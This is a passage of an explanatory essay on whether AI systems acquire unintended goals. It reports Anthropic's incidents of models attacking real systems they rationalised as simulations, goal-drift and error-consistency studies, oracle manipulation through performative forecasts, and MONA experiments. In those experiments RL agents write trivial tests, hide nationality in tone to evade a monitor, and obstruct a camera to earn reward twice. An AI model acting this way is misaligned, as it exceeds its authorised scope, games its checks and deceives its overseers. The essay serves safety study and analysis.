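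At first Anthropic accepted the models' own explanation that they had believed everything was a simulation. It later tested this by restarting Mythos 5 partway through the record and changing the evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the rest of the record were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model therefore seems to have concluded that it was in a simulation partly because this let it continue.

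Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but this may have been luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran the same situation.

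These incidents are good evidence about task goals. The models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours, got past repeated obstacles and did nothing except try to finish the exercise. Soares expects this persistence of any system that can complete long tasks, and here the models treated the limits of the exercise as another obstacle. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, worked together or tried to avoid oversight. It also searched 481 million records for other cases of similar severity and found none.

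Anthropic was investigating its own products, though METR has begun an independent investigation. The prompts were also unusually leading, since they asked the models to break into a computer and did not say which systems were off limits. Anthropic therefore thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

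Anthropic could not find a single cause in the models' training. Some records from RL contained the same kind of biased reasoning, but this reasoning did not become more common as training went on. Adding more training environments designed to teach good behaviour made it less common. The incidents show what an overly persistent agent can do, but it is unclear whether RL caused that persistence.

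### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal should tend to fail in the same direction each time, so a wrong goal is a poor explanation for failures that differ on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask whether more capable models will fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by acting without any consistent goal.

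They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. In these terms, error-incoherence is

error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance).

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to spend exactly $200 on a hotel, and on four attempts it spends $210, $250, $210 and $250. The average is $230, so the bias is 30 and its square is 900. Each attempt is $20 from the average, so the variance is 400. The total error is their sum, 1,300, and the error-incoherence is 400 ÷ 1,300, or about 0.31. An agent that spent $230 every time would have an error-incoherence of 0, because all of its error would be consistent. One that alternated between $180 and $220 would score 1, because its errors would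 average to zero.

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models. For the programming tasks, they recorded which tests each program passed and compared that result with a program that passes every test.

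The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty could have caused this. To check, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were substantially less consistent than those with less, but about as accurate. This makes difficulty a weaker explanation, but does not prove that reasoning itself makes models erratic. On many questions, a long argument can support almost any plausible answer, while a short one may support only one or two.

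Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for most of them, perhaps because they had more chance to correct their mistakes. Combining several answers also helped. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to a tenth of that of a single answer and leaves the bias unchanged. An agent that books tickets can't use this method so easily, because it would have to make ten purchases to compare them.

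The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned which point to aim for sooner than how to reach it reliably.

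Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to consistently pursue an unintended goal. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that their measure, error-incoherence, cannot support this conclusion. Error-incoherence is a proportion, so it does not depend on how large the error is. If an agent aims to spend $200 on a hotel and alternates between $199 and $201, its error-incoherence is 1, the maximum, even though it is always within a dollar of the target. A superintelligent system that pursued a harmful goal almost perfectly could also count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that gave the same wrong answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

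The post also objects that the paper emphasised the cases in which larger models were less consistent, although in most experiments consistency stayed the same or improved with size. In Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions.

In a reply, the research team accepted part of this criticism. They said "coherence" had been a confusing name because they had studied only whether errors are consistent across samples, not how few errors a model makes or whether its errors within one attempt fit together. They also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment, particularly for superintelligence. In the revised paper, they use the term "error-incoherence" and say that the effect of model size depends on the experiment.

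Even with this narrower meaning, the finding is useful for people who deploy agents. It suggests that when an agent fails at a long task, running it again may well produce a different result, so one good test run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. The finding concerns task goals, so a model with a hidden standing goal could answer every test question correctly because doing so served that goal, and none of its answers would add to the bias. Hägele and colleagues also note that bias could become the main source of error if developers reward the wrong thing, because a more capable model would then get better at pursuing the wrong objective.

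One of their examples does bear on standing goals. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time. A model with a strong and settled wish to keep running should have been more consistent. But what a model says about being switched off may be role-play, and a model that gives varied answers could still resist consistently if someone tried to switch it off.

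### Whether a goal lasts through a long run

Within a single attempt, an agent may start with the right goal and gradually stop pursuing it, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by having models manage a simulated investment fund. The prompt gave each model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some stocks served that goal, and others served a competing one, such as making a profit.

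To measure drift, the researchers compared an agent's investments under pressure to depart from its goal with those it made without that pressure. If it put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with pressure, its drift score was 0.2. They ran each experiment 20 times with each of four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

In one experiment, the agents received emails from unhappy investors and news about successful competitors, but no direct instruction to change their goal. All four agents drifted from the goal they had been given. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to reduce emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. Adding a few sentences to the prompt saying that this was the agent's only goal reduced the drift significantly. Appeals to helpfulness, such as an email arguing that higher profits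 would help pension funds, were more persuasive than blunt demands. The models' earlier training to be helpful evidently still influenced them while they pursued the goal in the prompt.

Another experiment tested whether a temporary goal could become permanent. The prompt told the agent to make money first, as a step towards reducing emissions later, and this first phase lasted between 2 and 64 simulated quarters. The agent then had to notice that the fund had reached a target size, sell its polluting stocks and buy cleaner ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. But in the hardest version, which combined the longest first phase with pressure from investors, it often failed to sell its polluting stocks and had a drift score of 0.72. The other models also did worse at selling the old stocks than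 at buying the right ones.

Arike and colleagues tested explanations other than a new goal for why an agent keeps pursuing profit after it should have stopped. They first replaced the record of the money-making phase with a single word repeated to the same length. Most of the drift towards profit disappeared, so the distance between the original instruction and the later decisions was not the main cause. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense. The more nonsense the record contained, the more the agent tended to depart from its instructions, which suggests that it was copying the pattern of its earlier behaviour. However, most of the correlations between the results of this test and the original drift were not statistically significant.

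The most informative test erased the agent's history but left its investments and instructions in place. Drift then no longer increased with the length of the first phase. If the model had come to value profit for its own sake, erasing the history should not have made so much difference. The apparent new goal, like the programming steps that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied, depended on the text in the model's context.

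The setting was artificial. Real fund managers rarely have to choose between two goals so clearly opposed, and the emails kept pushing in one direction. Some of the apparent drift may also have been reasonable, since an employee who keeps hearing that investors want higher profits might reconsider. Lack of ability also contributed, because stronger models were generally better at returning to the original goal after a long first phase. The models date from 2024 and ran in simple scaffolds. Even so, the test was too easy to measure drift reliably in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and agents can now finish much longer tasks.

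The experiment also tested only goals given in a prompt. Other studies have found models acting against their developers' oversight, sometimes trying to prevent changes to their values without being told to. Arike and colleagues think such behaviour could reflect goals that came from training. Erasing a conversation would not remove a goal learned in training, so the drift in their experiment gives little reason to expect such a goal to fade during a long task.

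## Tools and oracles: how they avoid goals and where they fail

If training can leave a model with goals nobody chose, one precaution is to build only tools and oracles, which cannot book a flight or attack a computer by themselves. But they can still affect the world through their answers, because people act on what they read.

### Compute, show, stop

Karnofsky's most precise description of tool AI is a short program, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI reprinted in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. The program turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes and uses it to score every possible action. It then shows the likely consequences of the highest-scoring action under different assumptions, and stops. A traveller who dislikes the suggested trip can change the budget and run the program again. Each scoring rule applies to only one request, so the program has no lasting goal.

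Earlier discussions had pictured an oracle as an AI with goals of its own, trapped in a box. Karnofsky thought a tool would need no box because it would have no motive to escape. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reproduces this part of his critique, includes his replies to several objections. One was that a tool would have to act to gather data. Karnofsky replied that it could work from the data it had and recommend collecting more, giving its reasons. Another was that advanced AI would come from a program that rewrites itself. Karnofsky thought such a process could run for a set number of rounds and then produce another tool. Someone might still build an agent to gain power, but he thought the remedy was security against reckless people rather than research into giving agents friendly goals.

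### The search inside the tool

Yudkowsky replied that searching for good plans is already a powerful form of optimisation. A program can't examine every possible action, so it has to choose which ones to consider. This is hard even when the problem is solving a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check where a sequence of moves leads, yet it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that improved on human work of this kind would have to do original research and write its own code. It would choose what to investigate based on where the investigation might lead, which is goal-directed behaviour even if this happens before the tool displays anything.

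It is also difficult to display a tool's result in a form that people can check. The chess computer Deep Blue could identify a pawn move as the only way to avoid losing, but its reason would be a tree of billions of possible lines of play. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to confirm for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted.

A developer could make the tool prefer plans that people will understand, but the tool would then have to predict how people react to its words, and those reactions would become part of what it optimises. Yudkowsky gives an example, borrowed from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that there is no cure and that death is certain and close, and the patient dies by suicide in despair. This outcome meets the request, because the disease is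 gone and the treatment cost nothing, and it also makes the tool's prediction true.

A fairly good answer to this example is to have the tool score plans as if the user were going to see a blank page, and have a separate program write the explanation without access to the scores. The patient's reaction would then no longer count in a plan's favour. A programmer can enforce this separation in ordinary software, but in a language model the same network does the calculation and produces the wording.

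Yudkowsky's argument shows that a capable planner must search in a goal-directed way, but not that it has goals for the world outside the calculation. A program that solves a Rubik's Cube searches hard but has no reason to influence the person holding the cube. The danger begins when an answer's score depends on what people do after they read it.

### When the best plan is an agent

A tool might also recommend that its user turn it into an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, argued that good plans make good use of whatever the user has, and that the AI is one of the most useful things the user has. Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest way to get to Miami in October. The best plan might be to give the tool a payment card and let it watch fares all night, ready to buy when they drop. Armstrong thought that the best plan for almost any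 goal would be some version of turning the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan. The tool could become an agent as a side effect, or people could end up consulting it so often, and following its advice so closely, that it was effectively an agent.

Some readers thought the instruction to stop would prevent this, because a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would disobey if it created an agent that makes paperclips forever. One reader remarked that Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when someone asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong answered that a tool could suggest a plan and stop, and the plan could still create an agent. He was sure of the argument only in a toy setting, and said the real question was how far it applied to realistic ones.

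Despite the essay's title, a tool can rank such a plan first without having a motive. A traveller who reads "give me your card" can refuse, and a developer can exclude plans that use the AI. These safeguards depend on someone noticing what the plan does. If it has 500 steps and the 312th installs some software, the user may not see that the software gives the tool a way to act. Many users would also knowingly accept such a plan, because agents save so much time.

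### Scoring an oracle for honesty

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling a superintelligent oracle, which has to release its answers however well it is confined. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

Much of the later work has concerned oracles that make forecasts, because there is a mathematical theory of how to reward honest forecasting. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can do no better, on average, than to report what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. One example is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q and the oracle announces p, its expected loss is

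q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is zero only when the announcement is honest. The term q(1 − q) is the loss that even a perfect forecaster has because the event is uncertain. The error measure used in pretraining is also strictly proper.

An honest forecast minimises expected loss under these rules only if it does not affect the event. A performative prediction changes the chance of the event it predicts. Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's forecasts of bank failures, and customers withdraw their money when a failure looks likely. If announcing a 40% chance makes the true chance 40%, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If announcing a 95% chance makes the true chance 95%, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Both forecasts are accurate, but an oracle selected for low loss will favour the 95% forecast, which helps cause the failure, because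 a near-certain event is easier to predict.

Such an oracle may not even be accurate, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) found in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. In their version of the bank example, announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run would make that the true probability. Under the Brier loss, however, the oracle does best by announcing 100%, which makes a run about 95% likely. Its expected loss is then 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an accurate forecast of 10% or 90%.

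Even a slight influence on the outcome is enough to distort a forecast. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening if the forecast is 70%, and each ten-point rise in the forecast raises the true chance by two points. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is then about 77%, which makes the true chance about 71%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

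*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways an oracle trained only on past events could still learn to exploit its influence, even though it can't affect the events it trains on. The oracle might search for the forecast with the best expected score, either because its designers built in the search or because training produced it. It might learn to pursue a good score on historical data and keep doing so once its forecasts affect events. Economic competition could also favour systems that score well partly because they influence events, even if nobody trained them to.

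### What a better scoring rule can do

For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that keep the highest-scoring forecast as close to the truth as anyone likes, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules reward accuracy exponentially more for some probabilities than for others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. An AI trained this way could forecast badly where accuracy earned little reward. They also proved that every rule that works for two outcomes has this flaw, and that no proper scoring rule works for three or more.

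They had more success with a different training procedure. The developer sees how often the event happens after a given forecast, treats that frequency as fixed, moves the forecast towards it, and repeats. In the bank example, a forecast that starts below 60% settles at 10%, and one that starts above 60% settles at 90%. The forecast becomes accurate either way, and nothing in the procedure favours outcomes that are easy to predict. But whether the bank survives may depend on where the forecast happened to start.

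### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to remove the oracle's interest in its own influence. Whenever someone asks their "counterfactual oracle" a question, there is a small chance of an erasure, which means that nobody will ever read the answer. An automated system then waits to see what happens and scores the forecast. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read its answer. The reward is therefore

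R = I × S,

where S is a proper score and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst, a superintelligent oracle with at least one answer that would persuade people to release it. Even this oracle would gain nothing by giving that answer, because it earns nothing when people read what it wrote. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads the forecast.

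The drawback is that people usually do read it. In an experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after people saw a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for the forecasts nobody saw, but not for the ones people saw. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct even when people saw it, but training didn't reward the network for giving it.

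This can be an advantage when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help people stop the predicted harm. A counterfactual oracle would estimate how likely the bank is to fail if nobody hears a warning, which is what a regulator needs to know. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imaginary world the system uses for planning.

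In the original design, the oracle learns only from answers that are erased before anyone reads them. If the system erases one answer in 100 and the oracle needs 1,000 scored examples, people will have to ask 100,000 questions. An automated system must also be able to check the results. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for example, someone has to test the treatment even when the forecast has been erased. Nobody can put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

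Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe, such as the names of companies on a stock exchange. People read every answer, so a forecast can still cause the outcome it predicts. The restriction is also weaker when several oracles work at once. Two oracles that can each send one of 32 messages can together send 1,024 combinations, some of which may be dangerous.

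### Two predictors in competition

Another approach is to ask what would happen under each possible response to the forecast. Hudson gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without this care and a 20% risk with it. No single forecast can be accurate for them, because a forecast of 90% leads to care, which lowers the risk to 20%, and a forecast of 20% leads to no care, which leaves the risk at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, at which the patients get no extra care and nine in ten of them die.

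The hospital could ask for one forecast with the care and another without it. But a single predictor could then steer the decision. If it reported a 90% risk without care and a higher risk with care, the doctors would withhold the care. The predictor would score well on its accurate 90% forecast, and nobody would discover that the other forecast was false.

Hudson proposes using two predictors and giving each its own score minus the other's. If both make the same forecast for the chosen treatment, the difference is zero however predictable the result is, so neither gains by steering the hospital towards an easy case. Each can also gain by correcting the other's false forecast. If one exaggerates the risk when care is given, the other can report the true 20%. A hospital that goes by the more favourable forecast for each option will then provide the care, and the honest predictor will score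 higher.

Hudson proved that when two predictors compete and neither can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the decision-maker chooses the best option and gets an honest forecast for it. Only scoring rules that make predictors compete can achieve this without building in a view of which outcomes are good.

Hudson also trained predictors in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. With ordinary training, the predictors learned to steer the simulated decision-maker towards actions whose outcomes were easy to predict. This made them more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all the actions. Making predictors compete prevented the steering and left the decision-maker better off. It also removed manipulation that a predictor had already learned.

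The proofs assume that both predictors have the same information. The predictors need to be strictly honest only about the option that the decision-maker takes, unless the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random. The options must also be detailed enough, because someone who asks only which restaurant to visit leaves room for a forecast that influences what they order. Finally, the scheme assumes that the predictors care only about their scores, so a lasting goal acquired in training could undermine it.

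### Approving one step at a time

Some designs let the system act but limit its goals. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action their overseer would rate most highly rather than the one that leads to the best result. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) and tested it at Google DeepMind.

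Ordinary RL gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it. MONA replaces those later rewards with a judgement:

credit for an action = its immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The overseer rates how useful each action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can learn long plans this way, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. An action that secretly prepares a later trick earns no extra credit, even if the overseer doesn't detect the trick, because the later reward doesn't count towards that action.

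In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another model rated the tests only on whether they were valid and correct. Ordinary RL taught Gemini to write correct but trivial tests, followed by programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, Gemini scored lower on the reward used in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had told Gemini to be a bad programmer at the start so that RL would have something to improve, which makes the experiment less realistic.

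In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that nationality indicated the correct decision every time, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary RL, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one. The monitor did not detect this. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made little difference.

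The last experiment used a simple grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one block into the hole, and the task ended when the camera saw it fall. Agents trained to plan far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera so that they could push in both and collect the reward twice, but the MONA agent didn't do this. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed this difference and also tested approval from a learned model. In that pilot, the agents didn't cheat, but they didn't learn the task well enough.

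The approval must not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the loan model, the agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone. An overseer who played out every plan and rated it by the final reward would recreate ordinary RL.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good plans that look bad to its overseer. AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way. In theory, an agent trained on approval that accurately reflects an expert's prospects will do at least as well as the expert, so MONA can improve on imitation, but it will usually get less reward than ordinary RL. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems, because developers could still detect and correct most cheating.

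The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that just prints the expected test results. Developers therefore have to make each step short enough to judge. They need the approval only during training, so MONA avoids the delay of having a person approve every action once the model is in use. But it removes only the incentive that RL creates, so a model whose character already includes long-term aims might still pursue them.

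### What a person can check

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A traveller can look up a fare to confirm it, and anyone can test a 20-move solution to a Rubik's Cube by making the moves. It is harder to check that a plan is the best one, because that requires knowing what the tool left out. A travel tool could ignore every hotel that paid no commission and still produce an itinerary in which everything was true.

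An oracle can also have a good track record because its forecasts cause the events they predict. Suppose that a regulator collects every case in which an oracle announced a 95% chance of bank failure and finds that 95% of those banks failed. The result would be the same whether the oracle had foreseen the failures or its announcements had caused them. To find out, the regulator would have to withhold some forecasts at random and see whether those banks failed less often. The drawback is that the withheld forecasts couldn't warn anyone.

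People also can't tell from an answer why the system gave it. An oracle with no goals and one that behaves well only until it gets more freedom could give the same answers for years. Much of the evidence about a trained network's goals therefore has to come from how developers trained it. That is why Bengio and colleagues want to train a predictor that never gains from the effects of its answers.

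## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no stake in outcomes

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wants to build a predictor that has no goals, then use it to make agents safer. He calls the design Scientist AI. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

### Limiting two parts of agency

Scientist AI keeps intelligence but limits affordances and goal-directedness, the other two components of agency in Bengio's account. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. By this standard, a program that learns only to match the frequency of rain has no preference about the weather, but a program whose developer counts errors on rainy days twice does have one. When the chance of rain is 50%, the first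 program learns to predict 50% and the second 67%.

The original 2025 design had a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions using those theories. Bengio and colleagues suggested using it to help scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and work out how to build smarter AI safely. They argued that more computing power would make the system safer, because its training has one best solution and more computing brings it closer to that solution.

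In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published in July 2026, Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the component they now call the predictor. Its ideal solution is the Bayesian posterior. Calculating this would mean starting with every possible causal explanation of the data, giving shorter ones more weight, and then adjusting the weights according to how well each explanation predicted the data. A statement's probability is the weighted average of its probabilities under each explanation. Nobody can do this calculation exactly, so a neural network has to approximate it.

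### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose a Miami hotel's website says, "We are five minutes' walk from the beach." An ordinary language model learns to write sentences like this. Scientist AI would handle the sentence in four steps.

First, software rewrites the sentence as "The hotel's website claimed in March 2026 that the hotel is five minutes' walk from the beach." The new sentence is true even if the hotel is lying. Bengio and colleagues call this contextualisation. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter the data as plain facts, and everything else enters as a claim that somebody made.

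Second, the predictor estimates the probability that the hotel really is a five-minute walk from the beach. Facts and claims have different formats in the data, so a user can ask what is true rather than what a hotel would say.

Third, a component called the explainer proposes hypotheses that could account for the claim. One of them must be that the claim is true. Another might be that the hotel timed the journey by car. The predictor then estimates how likely each hypothesis is and averages over them. If it gives the car hypothesis a probability of 50%, and gives the claim a probability of 5% if that hypothesis is true and 70% if it is false, the answer is

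0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.375.

Fourth, a scaffold determines whether to release the answer. It queries the predictor for the probability of a harm the designers specified, both if the answer is released and if it isn't. The hotel answer is harmless. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of someone who asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working but estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it. The scaffold compares log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the chance of harm were 1% without the answer, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7.

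Bengio and colleagues state the requirements for the first step but give no method for meeting them. A working version would have to identify sources and dates across a huge amount of text and decide which measurements to trust. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Bengio said that errors in a small percentage of the facts would probably make little difference.

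Data on psychology or politics pose a harder problem because they contain many claims and few verified facts. Bengio argues that the verified facts mainly teach the network the factual format, which it can then apply to other subjects. He expects the network to favor true explanations in those subjects because one fact can account for many claims. If the hotel is forty minutes from the beach, that fact explains the angry reviews, the taxi receipts and the map. When there is little evidence, he expects the predictor to give probabilities far from 0 and 1.

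This seems plausible when sources have independent access to the facts, but less so when nearly everyone shares the same mistake, because the simplest explanation of their agreement may be that they are right. Bengio and colleagues assume that the factual format will extend to new subjects, and say experiments should test this, for example by checking whether answers stay the same after paraphrase or translation.

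### What consequence invariance rules out

Contextualisation deals with the goals a model could pick up by imitating people, and consequence invariance with those it could pick up from rewards. Under consequence invariance, training never rewards a model for what its answers cause in the world.

This rules out RL in which the reward depends on the effects of a model's outputs, such as a human rater's approval or a confirmed booking. It also rules out rewards based on predicted effects, and choosing between saved versions of a model by how well they did after release. Rewarding a model for the accuracy of its future forecasts would also break the rule. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a forecaster trained this way might lie to people to get more computing power, or try to make the world simpler so that it is easier to predict.

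The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, and it can learn from records of what agents did and what happened next. Developers can add the later effects of its answers to the data for a new training run, but they cannot use those effects to adjust the current predictor. If several forecasts would each come true once announced, as in the bank run example, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit.

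Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, as a symmetry. If two futures were equally likely beforehand, such as heads and tails on a coin toss, swapping them should swap the predictor's answers. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. To bring the number to 5, a predictor would have to push it up from both 4 and −4. But by symmetry, a predictor that pushes up from 4 must push down from −4, so it can't steer towards 5 from every starting point.

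In the same example, the definition still allows steering towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which the paper does not analyse. The paper also does not establish exactly how the mathematical definition relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

Even if each training run follows the rule, a company could still select for consequences between runs by keeping the kinds of predictor its customers like and abandoning the others.

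### The safety bound

Training will stop before the predictor reaches the ideal solution, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. The designers first choose a harmful event. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, after the scaffold filters them, would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit compared with never answering.

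The paper then sorts all possible predictors into bands with similar training error and proves that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share within a band. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

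The argument that R is small concerns harms that need many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, the predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to many initially healthy users. This might require 100 wrong safety judgements for each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio made the general point that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

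The share of dangerous predictors depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. A single false belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could cause all 10,000 errors at once, and the share would then be 1%. The theorem does not assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues call the figures illustrative. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if a network can vary in ways that cause the relevant errors without much change in its training error.

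The argument that C is small relies on consequence invariance. If training never rewards a harmful effect, it does not directly select for the few predictors that would cause one. It could still select for them by accident, for instance if the features that make a predictor easy to train also make it more likely to be dangerous.

### What carries the proof

The proof takes a few lines of algebra once one assumes that C is finite. The bound is useful only if C × R is small, and nobody can calculate either number in practice. Researchers could train many networks and search for dangerous ones with similar training error. Finding many would show that R is not small, but R might not be small even if they found none.

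The argument resembles the counting argument for scheming, but it concludes that the dangerous systems are rare. Bengio and colleagues are more careful than that argument about the difference between how many systems of a kind are possible and how likely training is to produce one, and they give this difference a separate term, C. But most of the disagreement is about what C covers, namely which kinds of reasoning tend to result from training.

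The safety case makes two other important assumptions. The first is that the starting weights and the data are neutral, meaning nobody has arranged them to steer the predictor's answers. The second is that the ideal predictor is safe behind the same scaffold. Checking each answer separately doesn't establish this, because many small risks could add up to a large one. If the ideal predictor is safe, a predictor close enough to it will be safe too, whatever the values of C and R, but nobody knows how much training it would take to get that close.

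The paper also measures harm by the ideal predictor's estimate, not by what would actually happen. If the data contain no evidence of some hazard, a predictor could cause it and still not count as dangerous.

The proof does not cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, agents built on top of the predictor, attacks through cleverly worded questions, or interactions between several predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions rather than an absolute guarantee.

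### Hidden agency in the explainer

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the explainer, which they call the generator, need not be trustworthy, even though it has more freedom than the predictor and so might seem more likely to develop an unintended goal. In their view, it can produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as a neutral predictor evaluates them, much as a court can hear a biased lawyer and still reach a fair verdict.

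The explainer can also leave things out, as a biased lawyer might. If it never suggests that the hotel timed the journey by car, the predictor may give the claim too high a probability without misjudging any hypothesis it considered. Requiring the explainer to include the truth of the claim helps, but does not guarantee that it will include the best alternative. The main defence is that training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. People can also inspect the explanations, because they are in ordinary language.

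The predictor's own network could contain a hidden goal that never appears in an explanation. This is part of the wider problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. Bengio and colleagues say they have solved it only in part, because some of what the network represents may not be expressible in words. They argue that a hidden goal would still have to cause many coordinated errors to do serious harm, so the safety bound would apply. The defence against hidden agency therefore depends on whether predictors that make such errors are as rare as they expect.

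### Learning without experiments

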